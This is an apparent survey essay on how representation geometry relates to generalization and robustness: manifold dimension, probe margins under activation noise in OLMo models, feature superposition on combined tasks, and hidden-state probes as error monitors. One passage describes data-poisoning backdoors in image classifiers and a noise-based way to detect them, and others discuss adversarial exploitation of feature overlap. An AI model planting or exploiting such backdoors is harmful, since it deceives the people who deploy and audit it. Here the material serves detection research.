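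*On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Yadav, 2026) seems to contradict both. Among 52 ImageNet classifiers, those with a higher participation ratio in the final layer tended to be more accurate. After accounting for model size, the correlation was 0.67 when Yadav measured the ratio on ImageNet images and 0.75 on CIFAR-10 images.

Yadav computed the participation ratio over the images of all classes together, so it includes the distances between classes and can be high even when each class has a dimension of zero. Suppose a network with ten classes has collapsed completely, so that each class is a single point and all the points are equally far apart. The ten points together vary equally in nine directions and have a participation ratio of 9.

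The strongest challenge comes from Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, because they examined transfer directly. They trained linear classifiers on the features of 260 image models and compared several measures that need no labels. The most reliable was intrinsic dimension, estimated from each image's two nearest neighbors. Lower values went with higher accuracy, with rank correlations of −0.76 on flowers, −0.60 on CIFAR-100, −0.37 on food, −0.21 on satellite images and −0.18 on places. The reliability of intrinsic dimension also varied with the models' architecture and training.

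On the same flower dataset, Chou and colleagues got the opposite result. The version with the higher effective dimension did better in 14 of the 15 pairs and tied in the other. The studies differ in which images they measured:

| Study | Images used to measure dimension | Measure of success | Dimension of better networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chou and colleagues | One training class at a time | Probe accuracy on new classes | Higher |
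| Yu and colleagues | Neighbors among natural photographs | ImageNet accuracy | Lower |
| Yadav | All classes together | Accuracy | Higher |
| Arputharaj and colleagues | Neighbors within the new dataset | Accuracy on that dataset | Lower |

Arputharaj and colleagues measured dimension on the flower images, where a low value may mean that each species forms a simple, compact cluster. Chou and colleagues measured it on ImageNet, where a low value may mean that the network has discarded details needed to distinguish flowers. Both results can hold for the same network. The 2025 study of rich training offers some support for this reading, because the new CIFAR-100 classes were more spread out, with larger cloud radii, in the networks that transferred worst.

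The studies also compared different sets of models. Arputharaj and colleagues used models of many sizes and training methods, some of which are better than others at most tasks, while Chou and colleagues used two versions of the same architecture. Computing both dimensions for the same pairs of networks would show whether the choice of images explains the disagreement.

A developer who has unlabeled images from the new task can use the approach of Arputharaj and colleagues, in which a low dimension is the better sign. If only the original training data is available, the developer has to rely on the dimension of the old classes, and a low value is then a warning.

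## Noise tolerance of language-model probes after accuracy saturates

The margin of a linear probe is exact and takes little compute, so probes on language models are a good way to check whether margins keep changing after accuracy levels off. In Reblitz-Richardson's study of OLMo-2 1B, the accuracy of the probes for morally loaded sentences stays near 95% from step 4,000 on, so it can't distinguish between 33 of the 37 snapshots. To look for differences between them, Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the activations and measured how much the probe could tolerate.

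### Critical noise

The data are 240 sentence pairs, 192 for training and 48 for testing, which gives 96 test texts. At each layer, Reblitz-Richardson trains a probe on clean activations and then leaves it unchanged. Each text has 2,048 activations at that layer. Reblitz-Richardson adds an independent Gaussian random number with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every one of them and lets the probe classify the noisy result. The critical noise is the smallest tested $\sigma$ at which accuracy $A(\sigma)$ falls below 0.6, where guessing would give 0.5:

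$$\sigma^* = \min\{\sigma \in \{0.1,\ 0.3,\ 1,\ 3,\ 10\} : A(\sigma) < 0.6\}.$$

If accuracy never falls that low, the highest level counts as the critical noise. The average over the 16 layers gives one number per snapshot.

### How critical noise depends on the margins

Noise changes the probe's score, $w \cdot h + b$, by a Gaussian amount with standard deviation $\sigma \lVert w \rVert$. The margin is this score divided by $\lVert w \rVert$, so the noise moves each text toward or away from the boundary by a random distance with standard deviation $\sigma$. If text $i$ has margin $m_i$, the accuracy expected under noise is

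$$A(\sigma) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Phi\left(\frac{m_i}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard Gaussian number is less than $x$.

The table applies this formula to four sets of margins, all with perfect accuracy on clean data. The last set belongs to model B from the five-item example.

| Margins | Accuracy at $\sigma = 1$ | $\sigma$ at which accuracy is 95% | $\sigma$ at which accuracy is 60% |
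|---|---|---|---|
| All 2 | 97.7% | 1.22 | 7.9 |
| All 0.5 | 69.1% | 0.30 | 2.0 |
| All 3 | 99.9% | 1.82 | 11.8 |
| 5, 0.2, 6, 0.1, 4 | 82.4% | 0.12 | 11.8 |

Adding noise distinguishes the probe with margins of 2 from the one with margins of 0.5, although their clean accuracy is the same. At an accuracy threshold of 60%, however, it does not distinguish model B from a model with a margin of 3 on every item. Near that threshold, $\Phi(x)$ is close to $0.5 + 0.4x$, so accuracy depends almost entirely on the average margin. Critical noise is then about four times that average, unless a few margins are much larger than the rest, and model B's two narrow margins hardly affect it. A threshold of 95% would have revealed them, because critical noise would be 0.12 for model B and 1.82 for the model with uniform margins.

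Reblitz-Richardson attributes critical noise to both margin and redundancy, where redundancy means that a model may encode a property in many directions at once. The formula contains only margins, so redundancy can affect a fixed linear probe's critical noise only through them, and copies of the property that the probe ignores have no effect. Suppose four activations each equal +1 or −1 according to the label. A probe that uses one of them has a margin of 1, while a probe that weights all four equally has a margin of $4/\sqrt{4} = 2$.

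The coarse set of noise levels loses some of this information. A probe whose accuracy falls to 60% at a noise level of 7.9 gets a critical noise of 10, and one that falls to 60% at 2.0 gets 3. Any probe with uniform margins above about 2.5 also gets 10, so this measure has a ceiling too. With 96 texts, accuracy near 60% also varies by about 5 percentage points from one draw of noise to the next. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* averages over ten draws to reduce this variation, but computing $A(\sigma)$ directly from the margins requires no draws.

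### A decline that came from activation size

In an earlier version of the paper, Reblitz-Richardson reported that mean critical noise fell from 10.0 at step 4,000 to 6.1 at step 36,000. The last layers stayed at 10 while the first layers dropped to 1.8, so early layers seemed to become steadily more fragile while accuracy stayed flat. But at step 4,000 every layer had reached the maximum of 10, which hid how much noise the probes could tolerate. The revised figures, which must include noise levels above 10, show a steeper fall, from 18.3 to 4.7.

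All the noise in the earlier version was in raw units, but activation sizes differ between layers and between snapshots. Reblitz-Richardson wrote in that version that the finding would be undermined if it vanished once the noise was scaled to the activations, but had not yet run that check.

In the revised analysis, activation size grew about eightfold with depth. Suppose two layers separate the sentences equally well, but the later layer's activations are eight times as large. A margin of 0.5 in the earlier layer becomes 4 in the later one, and the noise needed to lower accuracy to 60% rises from 2.0 to 15.8. The later layer looks far more robust only because its activations are on a larger scale. Differences in scale also made AlexNet's raw margins impossible to compare.

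The remedy is to measure noise in units of each layer's typical activation, its root mean square $r$. With $\sigma = cr$, the formula becomes

$$A(c) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Phi\left(\frac{m_i}{c\,r}\right),$$

so the rescaled critical noise is about four times the average of the normalized margin $m_i/r$. On this scale the decline disappeared. Mean critical noise was 13.8 when accuracy leveled off and 15.0 at the end. The flat accuracy curve had not concealed any general loss of robustness.

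The activations must have shrunk during training, because the raw values fell while the rescaled ones stayed level. Dividing the raw averages by the rescaled ones gives about 1.3 at the start and 0.3 at the end, which suggests that the activations shrank to roughly a quarter of their original size.

A critical noise of 14 means that the noise in each activation is 14 times the size of a typical activation. The probe can tolerate this much because it uses only one direction out of 2,048, and most of the noise falls in the others. Dividing 14 by the factor of four gives an average margin of about 3.5 typical activations. This is small compared with the length of the whole activation vector, which is $\sqrt{2048} \approx 45$ typical activations.

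Root mean square is also an imperfect unit, because adding the same constant to an activation for every text can make $r$ larger without changing how well the texts separate. Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem for hidden-layer margins by using total variation, which is calculated after subtracting the mean.

The earlier version also included a harder test, with pairs such as "She lied to her parents to protect her younger brother today" and the same sentence with "humiliate" in place of "protect". Probe accuracy leveled off near 77%. Raw critical noise fell from 4.65 at step 7,000 to 2.46 at step 30,000, and Reblitz-Richardson confirmed the fall with four different splits of the data into training and test pairs. Using several splits guards against a lucky one, but it can't reveal a change in activation size, because all four use activations from the same snapshots. A fourfold shrinkage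 in activation size would more than account for the decline.

The decline did not recur in the larger OLMo-3 7B, even in raw units. Its mean critical noise rose from 2.7 to 5.1 over the first 353,000 steps, then stayed near 5.3 until step 1.4 million.

### Comparing two architectures

The same confound affects comparisons between models. *Output Dilution* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared OLMo-2 1B with OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model from the same laboratory. Each layer of OLMoE contains 64 small subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token (a word or part of a word) through eight of them. The best probe on each model scored 99.0% (95 of 96 test texts), but mean critical noise was 3.81 for OLMo-2 and 0.92 for OLMoE, a 4.2-fold difference.

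Reblitz-Richardson traced the difference to averaging the experts' outputs. The corresponding part of OLMo-2 produces outputs 74 times as large as this average, so a fixed amount of noise overwhelms the moral information sooner. The information is still there, since probes on almost every individual expert exceeded 75% accuracy.

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* tests this explanation with its six moral probes. In raw units, the average critical noise was 5.0 for OLMo-2 and 2.2 for OLMoE, a ratio of about 2.3. When the noise was scaled to each layer's activations, the values were 10.0 and 8.2, and the ratio fell to 1.2. The 10.0 may be just the highest noise level tested, in which case the true ratio would be larger. Still, activation size seems to account for much of OLMoE's apparent fragility.

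The appropriate unit depends on the disturbance. If an engineer steers a model by adding a fixed-length vector to its activations, the same vector will disturb OLMoE more, and the raw figure is the relevant one. Rounding errors in floating-point arithmetic grow with the size of the numbers, so the rescaled figure is more appropriate for them.

### Fine-tuning on three kinds of text

One difference remained after the rescaling. Reblitz-Richardson took the OLMo-2 1B snapshot from step 1,000, when the best probe accuracy was about 80%, and trained it further on three separate corpora. The training used LoRA, which adds a small number of weights and trains only those. One corpus contained fables and fairy tales, another contained templated moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and the third contained non-moral text by Darwin.

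| Corpus | Tokens | Training loss, start and end | Best probe accuracy | Raw critical noise, as first reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fables and fairy tales | 247,000 | 4.3, 4.0 | 74.0% | 7.38 |
| Moral templates | 500,000 | 5.5, 1.0 | 75.0% | 5.63 |
| Darwin | 420,000 | 5.0, 4.4 | 75.0% | 6.94 |

On 96 test texts, the difference between 74.0% and 75.0% is a single text. In a revised analysis based on the margins and on rescaled noise, the template model had a critical noise of 1.37, which is 22% lower than the 1.75 and 27% lower than the 1.87 of the other two models. The confidence interval for one of these differences barely excludes zero, so the evidence for that difference is weak.

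Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the model memorized the templates and so formed narrow features that small disturbances can disrupt. The sharp drop in training loss fits the memorization part of this explanation. The repetition came from within the template corpus, not from more passes through it. Each run processed about two million tokens, which is roughly four passes through the templates but eight through the fairy tales.

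The link from memorization to narrow margins is less certain. All three probes are tied at about 75% accuracy, and the texts they misclassify have negative margins, which lower the average. Fine-tuning on templates may have moved correctly classified texts closer to the boundary or misclassified texts further onto the wrong side. Only the first would be fragility hidden behind correct answers. The full distribution of margins could distinguish the two.

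The accuracies also come from the best layer of each model, while the raw critical noise is an average over all layers. Lower accuracy at the other layers could explain some of the gap. Each corpus apparently had only one fine-tuning run, with no fixed random seed, so another run might have given a different gap.

### Noise judged by the model's own answers

In *APEX*, Ren, Luo and Li (2026) also add Gaussian noise to activations, but they observe the network's own prediction instead of a probe's. They run each image through an image classifier up to 1,000 times, with noise added after every activation function. An image's escape noise is the smallest $\sigma$ at which the network gives its original answer in at most half of these runs. The output stops depending on the input only at higher noise levels, although Reblitz-Richardson describes escape noise as the point where this happens.

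The half-way threshold would not work for a linear probe. If a flat boundary separates two classes, a text is more likely than not to stay on its side, however strong the noise. Images in APEX can reach the threshold because noise can push them into any of several other classes, and because the layers after the noise bend the boundaries.

Ren and colleagues trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with different shares of random labels. Average escape noise fell as the share of random labels rose. Adding noise to the images or weights instead of the activations gave no consistent trend. However, all the networks received noise of the same raw size, so differences in the size of their activations could explain part of the trend.

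Escape noise also varies between images in a single network, and a difference in overall scale can't explain this. It was lower for images that a network classifies correctly only if they were in its training data, which is a sign of memorization. Standard estimates of memorization require training many networks, but escape noise can be measured in just one. Softmax confidence rose steadily during training while escape noise hardly changed, so the two don't measure the same thing.

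The result closest to a hidden failure concerns backdoors, which an attacker creates by adding a few altered images to the training data so that the network answers with a chosen class whenever a certain pattern appears. The network behaves normally on ordinary images, so an accuracy test doesn't reveal the backdoor. Ren and colleagues applied noise so strong that the image no longer influenced the answer. In a ReLU network, the noise's contribution to the output grows in proportion to $\sigma$ while the image's contribution stays bounded, so when $\sigma$ is large enough the answers depend only on the network and the noise.

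When noise drowns out the input, clean networks spread their answers over many classes. Networks with a backdoor gave the attacker's class in the vast majority of runs, across five kinds of attack and three combinations of architecture and dataset. The signal was weaker in a vision transformer, whose answers first concentrated on the attacker's class and then partly spread out again as the noise increased. This test detects a bias that remains under heavy noise. It does not measure margins, so a network with wide margins on every ordinary image could still fail it.

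### From fragile probes to failures in use

In Reblitz-Richardson's experiments, the noise makes only the probe fail, and the probe is not part of the model. The experiments therefore do not show that a model with low critical noise fails at any task. They cover only English sentences and models from the OLMo family.

A probe may also be most accurate at a layer that has little effect on the answers. In the last OLMo-3 7B snapshot, probe accuracy peaked at layer 10 (of layers 0 to 31), but intervening on the activations had the largest effect on morally relevant output at layer 0. Reblitz-Richardson calls this comparison exploratory, and the best probing layer is uncertain because many layers score close to 100%. Still, the comparison is a reason not to assume that a fragile probe at some layer means fragile behavior.

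Random noise is also a weak test of robustness. An attacker who can choose the direction needs to move a text's activations by just over 2 to flip a text with a margin of 2. Random noise that reduces a probe with uniform margins of 2 to 60% accuracy has a total length of about $7.9 \times 45 \approx 357$, roughly 180 times as much. A systematic change, such as an update that shifts all of a model's embeddings in the same direction, can also lower accuracy far more than random noise of the same length.

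*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) links noise to behavior more directly by testing probes that predict a model's benchmark scores. The researchers added noise to the weights of an OLMo-3 7B snapshot, in proportion to the weights' typical size. The actual score fell from 0.498 to 0.459 at a relative noise level of 0.1 and to 0.292 at 0.2. The probe's prediction fell from 0.516 to 0.504 and 0.456, respectively. The probe ranked the three versions correctly but predicted less than a third of the larger drop.

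That probe detects damage that has already lowered the score, whereas an early warning would have to come while the scores are still equal. The three fine-tuned models would allow a test of whether critical noise gives such a warning, because they have matching probe accuracies but different critical noise. If the template model's moral judgments changed more often than the others' when someone reworded the sentences, its lower critical noise would have predicted a failure in behavior.

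## Overlapping feature directions and failures on combined tasks

Most inputs have several properties at once. If a model represents these properties along overlapping directions, each one interferes with how the others are read and, like random noise, can push the model's activations toward a decision boundary. A test that checks one property at a time can't detect this interference, so a model can get a perfect score despite it.

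### How overlap uses up margin

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents as a direction in its activations. A later layer can read the feature by measuring how far the activations extend in that direction. In a layer with 512 activations, at most 512 directions can all be perpendicular to one another, but networks often need more. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives the example of ResNet-18, which computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 activations. A layer can store more features than it has activations by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues studied this in small artificial networks in 2022. Superposition can work because only a few features are present in any one input, so most overlaps have no effect.

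Suppose a layer with two activations represents three features by the directions A = (1, 0), B = (0.3, 0.95) and C = (0.3, −0.95). B and C each overlap A by 0.3. A later layer treats a feature as present if its reading is above 0.5.

| Features present | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C | Features detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | A |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | −0.82 | B |
| C | 0.3 | −0.82 | 1 | C |
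| A and B | 1.3 | 1.3 | −0.52 | A and B |
| B and C | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.18 | A |

Every feature passes when tested alone. When B and C occur together, their overlaps with A add up to 0.6, so the later layer detects A even though it is absent. The layer also misses B and C, because they point in nearly opposite directions and mostly cancel each other out.

If all three directions were perpendicular, every reading in the single-feature tests would be 0 or 1, which is 0.5 away from the threshold. Overlap reduces that margin to 0.2 when B or C is present alone. This smaller margin is a warning that someone checking only the detections would miss.

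Some overlap is unavoidable. If $M$ features share $d$ dimensions, a standard result called the Welch bound says that at least one pair must overlap by

$$\sqrt{\frac{M-d}{d\,(M-1)}}$$

or more. For three features in two dimensions, this is 0.5. For 1,000 classes in 512 dimensions, it is only about 0.03, and 17 overlaps of that size would have to add up before an absent feature read above 0.5. A shortage of dimensions therefore doesn't by itself imply large overlaps in a large network.

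Overlap doesn't have to cause errors either. In the example, only the combination of B and C produces the activations (0.6, 0). A later layer that could recognize every combination would make no mistakes. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, argue that real networks are unlikely to decode their activations so well, and that errors should be more common when the features overlap more. They prove that if each direction used for decoding is off by at most $\eta$ and $k$ features are present, the extra error is at most $\eta k$ times the spectral norm of the matrix of feature directions. For two features at an angle $\theta$, that norm is $\sqrt{1 + |\cos\theta|}$, which rises only from 1 for perpendicular directions to 1.41 for parallel ones. This makes overlap a plausible cause of errors but gives no reason to expect a sharp rise in failures.

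### Questions that combine two facts

Lu and colleagues tested the idea on two-step questions, such as what year the author of *1984* was born. They used 26 datasets and three language models, and kept only questions for which a model could answer both steps separately (in this example, who wrote *1984* and when George Orwell was born). Accuracy on the separate steps was therefore 100%, but the models still failed on 60% to 79% of the combined questions.

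To score a question, they run the model on each step separately and record the activations at the last token in one layer. Their measure, compositional interference, is

$$\mathrm{CI} = \max_{i \in S} \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{j \in S} |\cos(a_i, a_j)|,$$

where $S$ is the set of features relevant to the question and $a_i$ is the direction of feature $i$. With two directions, this equals $(1 + |\cos\theta|)/2$, so it runs from 0.5 for perpendicular directions to 1 for parallel ones. In the three-feature example, it is 0.65 for A and B, which the later layer reads correctly, and 0.91 for B and C, which it doesn't. Whereas measures of class manifolds describe a network as a whole, this one gives each combination its own score.

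However, when $S$ contains only two directions, the measure doesn't account for absent features. In three dimensions, B and C could be perpendicular to each other and still each overlap A by 0.3. The interference between B and C would then be as low as possible, but the readout for A would still be 0.6.

Lu and colleagues sorted questions by interference and divided them into groups. For Llama-3.2-3B, they report a correlation of −0.855 between the groups' interference and their average accuracy. Across individual questions, the correlation was only −0.210.

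Averaging can produce such a difference because it removes the variation within each group. If accuracy fell from 30% to 10% in equal steps across ten equally spaced groups, the correlation would be −1 across the groups but only about −0.16 across individual questions. Although the group correlation shows a steady trend, the question-level correlation is the better guide to how well interference predicts a particular failure.

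| Model | Correlation across questions | Area under precision-recall curve | Same area for a random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.210 | 0.873 | 0.784 |
| OLMo-7B | −0.146 | 0.836 | 0.786 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −0.207 | 0.699 | 0.603 |

The last column shows the expected area when questions are ranked at random, which equals each model's failure rate. Ranking by interference did better than random ranking in all three models. In OLMo and Qwen, though, accuracy did not rise steadily within roughly the first 10% of the ranking, so the questions with the most overlap weren't always the hardest. Lu and colleagues suggest that very similar directions may sometimes reinforce each other instead of interfering.

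As with critical noise, the choice of baseline can also reverse the conclusion here. Questions of the same type have similar activations, which can hide the differences between individual questions, so Lu and colleagues subtract the average activations of each group of similar questions. Without this step, the correlation between overlap and accuracy for Llama was positive (+0.178), and the ranking was slightly worse than random.

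### Predictions made after the fact

Lu and colleagues compared their rankings with failures on existing question sets and did not publish predictions before measuring those failures. They could compute the interference for a question without running the combined question, but they chose the layer using a validation set of 10% of the data, for which they already knew whether the model had succeeded. A developer would also need results on some combined questions before ranking the rest.

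The main comparison for the language models is with random ranking, which is a weak baseline. Two simple alternatives would be the model's confidence in its answers to the separate steps and the average difficulty of each type of question, neither of which requires measuring angles between activations. Lu and colleagues also measured the overlaps without changing them, so something else that makes two questions similar could be causing the failures.

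They did test simpler explanations in small transformers trained on SCAN, an artificial task in which a model translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. There they could count how often each word, and each pair of words, occurred in the training data. Interference correlated more strongly with correctness than either count did in 11 of 13 settings, but the correlations were modest, at most 0.28 in size. Interference also generally predicted failure among commands with the same number of concepts, so it was not just a measure of length.

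Another SCAN experiment tested whether the overlaps contain information specific to a particular model. Lu and colleagues trained networks on identical data with different random seeds and kept 75 with accuracy below 99%. These networks averaged 98.6% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. For each network, they compared a ranking based on its own overlaps with the 74 rankings based on the other networks' overlaps.

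On average, a network's own ranking predicted its failures better than about 41 of the 74 rankings borrowed from other networks. Chance would give 37, so the difference is small, though statistically significant. Most of the predictive information may therefore be common to all the networks. If so, interference would be more useful for finding hard commands than for choosing between networks with equal scores.

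### Facts in other languages

The same measure can predict which facts a model will fail to recall in another language. Lu and colleagues obtained a fact's direction from an English question, such as one about the capital of Spain. They represented the target language by the main directions in which activations vary on ordinary text in that language. Interference is high if the fact's direction overlaps strongly with those directions. This method requires text in the target language, but no translation of the question.

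With Llama-3.2-3B, interference ranked failures better than chance in all ten languages tested. For Dutch, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.419, compared with 0.219 for a random ranking. The gain was smaller for Korean, at 0.769 compared with 0.710. The correlations across individual facts ranged from −0.288 for Dutch to −0.081 for Chinese. Because each comparison is within one language, the results can't simply reflect that the model knows some languages better than others.

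The measure also beat random ranking in 19 of 20 combinations of language and model for Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, 18 of them significantly. The exception was Chinese in Qwen, where it scored 0.226 against 0.237 for random ranking. Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen, which was trained on a large amount of Chinese, may recall some facts directly in Chinese instead of combining an English fact with a language, which would make the angle between the two irrelevant.

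Lu and colleagues also examined whether interference could help developers choose which topics to translate first. They compared whole topics, such as national capitals, in Llama-3.2-3B, with 20 topics in each of ten languages. On facts held out from tuning, interference had a significant negative correlation with accuracy in only five of the languages, so it is a less reliable guide to topics than to individual facts.

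### An attacker's use of overlap

Natural inputs may rarely combine B and C, but an attacker can combine them deliberately. Suppose an image contains only B and the reading of A is 0.3. Adding C at two-thirds strength raises the reading of A to 0.5, the detection threshold. If the directions were perpendicular, no amount of B or C would affect the reading of A. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* makes the same argument for networks with many features: overlaps are manageable on natural inputs because most features are absent, but an attacker can create combinations that natural data never contain.

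In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) conclude that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial vulnerability. Superposition could also help explain why adversarial training often lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. If a network has to reduce overlap between features to become more robust, it may have room for fewer of them.

But overlap can't be the only cause of fragility. The networks of Shah and colleagues were easy to fool because they relied on a single simple feature, which would make a network fragile even if all its feature directions were perpendicular. The shortest path to a boundary may also run along the feature the attacker wants to change, without involving any other.

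### Neurons with a single job

Part of the original case for superposition came from neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as a well-known neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread this evidence. In the original InceptionV1, an image classifier, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. After improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% were.

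Cammarata also estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activations and one for negative. These figures are preliminary and depend on how strong an activation must be to count and on what counts as one job.

Related work from November 2026 mostly supports this picture. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that most neurons in another Qwen model have one role, or one that matters far more than the rest, although some have several unrelated roles. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both in a prompt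 about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and in one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems to mix unrelated subjects when judged by its inputs, but its output is the same in both cases. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

No one has independently tested the 90% estimate yet. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, plans to do so and has so far measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions nearly unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. More active neurons mean more contributions that could interfere, although many neurons may contribute to the same feature.

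Feature directions can overlap even when each neuron responds to only one feature. In a transformer, neurons add their outputs to the residual stream, a shared list of numbers that later layers read. Suppose three neurons, one each for features A, B and C, write the three directions from the example into a residual stream of two numbers. When B and C occur together, a later layer still reads A at 0.6.

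Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects typical language models to compress features in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that even perfectly separated features must pass through the residual stream's limited number of dimensions, so strong connections can form between features that never interact in ordinary data. An unfamiliar combination could activate such a connection for the first time. Lu and colleagues measured their angles in the residual stream, so their results are compatible with neurons that have no superposition.

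Angles may still be too simple to describe how a model combines features. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained pairs of vectors. Each vector steered a language model toward one task when added to its activations, but adding both could steer it toward an unrelated task. This resembles the false detection of A, but Hewitt also trained a single vector that steered toward four different tasks at four different lengths. Changing a vector's length doesn't change its angle to any other vector, so compositional interference would be the same in all four cases. Hewitt trained the vectors to have these effects, so the results show that such behavior is possible but not how often it occurs in ordinary use.

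## Warnings during use: hidden states compared with output confidence

A language model already computes a probability for every possible next token, so a warning based on its hidden states is useful only if it flags errors that these probabilities don't reveal.

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers*, looked for such a warning in models from seven families running on Wikipedia text. If a model gave a token a probability of $p$, the loss on that token is $-\ln p$, so worse predictions have higher losses. Suppose a model gives its most likely token a probability of 0.9 at two places in a text. At the first place, that token comes next, and the loss is 0.11. At the second, the next token is one the model gave a probability of 0.01, and the loss is 4.6. The top probability is the same in both places, so it can't be used to distinguish them. Carmichael tested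 whether a linear probe on an earlier layer could distinguish such cases.

On GPT-2 124M, a small model from 2019, the rank correlation between the probe's score and the loss was 0.514. When Carmichael controlled for the model's confidence, the correlation fell to 0.289. An earlier version of the paper gave 0.549 and 0.282.

### Removing what the output already shows

A probe can predict the loss just by decoding the model's confidence from the activations, because difficult tokens tend to have both a low top probability and a high loss. Carmichael removes this overlap from both the probe's training labels and the evaluation.

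To make the labels, Carmichael fits a linear regression that predicts each token's loss from its top probability and the length of its activation vector. A token gets the label 1 if its loss is higher than predicted and 0 otherwise, so a 1 means the model did worse than its confidence suggested. The probe learns to predict these labels from the activations.

For the evaluation on new text, Carmichael converts the probe scores, losses, top probabilities and activation lengths to ranks. A linear fit then removes from the first two whatever the last two can explain, and the correlation between the remainders is the partial correlation. With a single control variable, it is

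$$r_{s\ell \cdot p} = \frac{r_{s\ell} - r_{sp}\, r_{\ell p}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{sp}^2)(1 - r_{\ell p}^2)}},$$

where $s$ is the probe score, $\ell$ the loss and $p$ the top probability. Suppose the top probability has a correlation of −0.6 with the score and −0.7 with the loss. A probe that picked up nothing except confidence would then still have a correlation of 0.42 with the loss. A raw correlation of 0.50 shrinks to a partial correlation of 0.14.

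Across 14 models, the two controls removed an average of 60% of the raw correlation. The remaining correlation was not an artifact of the method, since probes trained on shuffled labels averaged only 0.014 on GPT-2.

The top probability is only part of the output. Suppose it is 0.5 in each of two predictions. In the first, the other half goes to a single rival token, so the loss is 0.69 whichever of the two comes next. In the second, the other half is spread evenly over 1,000 tokens, so the loss is 0.69 half the time and 7.6 the other half. A hidden-state probe that detects this spread predicts the loss better than the top probability does, but so does the entropy of the output probabilities, which requires no access to hidden states.

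When Carmichael added entropy to the controls, the correlation fell from 0.289 to 0.211 for GPT-2 and from 0.240 to 0.103 for Qwen 2.5 7B, a newer model. The final Qwen correlation was less than a sixth of the raw one, 0.650.

Carmichael also trained a small network to predict the loss from the last layer's activations, from which the model computes its output. Adding this network's predictions to the two standard controls cut the correlation from 0.288 to 0.140 at layer 8 of GPT-2. Carmichael interprets the remaining correlation as information that the output does not contain. For Qwen 2.5 7B, however, the correlation was 0.137 after this control, higher than the 0.103 after the entropy control. The small network therefore did not capture some information that the simple entropy formula extracts from the output, so the true remaining correlation may be smaller.

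### Which models keep the extra signal

| Models | Correlation after the standard controls | After adding the last-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.313 | 0.156 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.300 | 0.144 |
| GPT-2, four sizes | 0.288 to 0.296 | 0.084 to 0.151 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.286 | 0.120 |
| Qwen 2.5, six sizes | 0.214 to 0.275 | 0.059 to 0.144 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.216 | 0.161 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.191 | 0.059 |
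| Pythia, six sizes | 0.208 to 0.382 | 0.088 to 0.169 |
| Pythia with 24 layers and 16 heads, three models | 0.100 to 0.106 | −0.012 to 0.043 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.091 | 0.031 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.093 | −0.002 |

The Pythia models are the best test of architecture because their developers trained them all on nearly the same data with the same general recipe. The three that lost the signal all have 24 layers and 16 attention heads, the units that let a token draw on earlier tokens. Size doesn't explain the pattern, since two of the three have 1.4 billion parameters and one has 410 million, while the 1-billion-parameter model in between kept the signal. No other Pythia model has 24 layers or 16 heads, so the comparison can't show which of the two matters, or whether either does.

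Training matters too, despite the paper's title. Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B all have 32 layers, 32 heads and 4,096 activations per layer, yet their correlations are 0.313, 0.240 and 0.093.

The signal also rose and fell during training. In Pythia 1.4B, the correlation was 0.314 at step 1,000, 0.113 at step 32,000, 0.214 at step 64,000 and 0.106 at the end. If training had stopped at step 64,000, this model would have counted as one that keeps the signal. The final model predicts text better than Pythia 1B but kept less than half as much of the signal, so a developer who compared only their prediction scores would not notice the difference in signal.

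Carmichael describes the decline as training erasing information that a monitor could have used. Alternatively, the model may have learned to use this information in its output probabilities, leaving the probe with nothing to add. The better predictions of Pythia 1.4B fit this second explanation. Deciding between the two would require checking whether output confidence detects errors better in the models that lost the signal.

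### How many extra errors the probe finds

Carmichael also counted the errors that the probe flagged and confidence missed. Any token with a loss above the median counts as an error, so half of all tokens are errors. When each monitor flagged 20% of the tokens on GPT-2 124M, the probe found 14.9% of all errors that confidence had missed.

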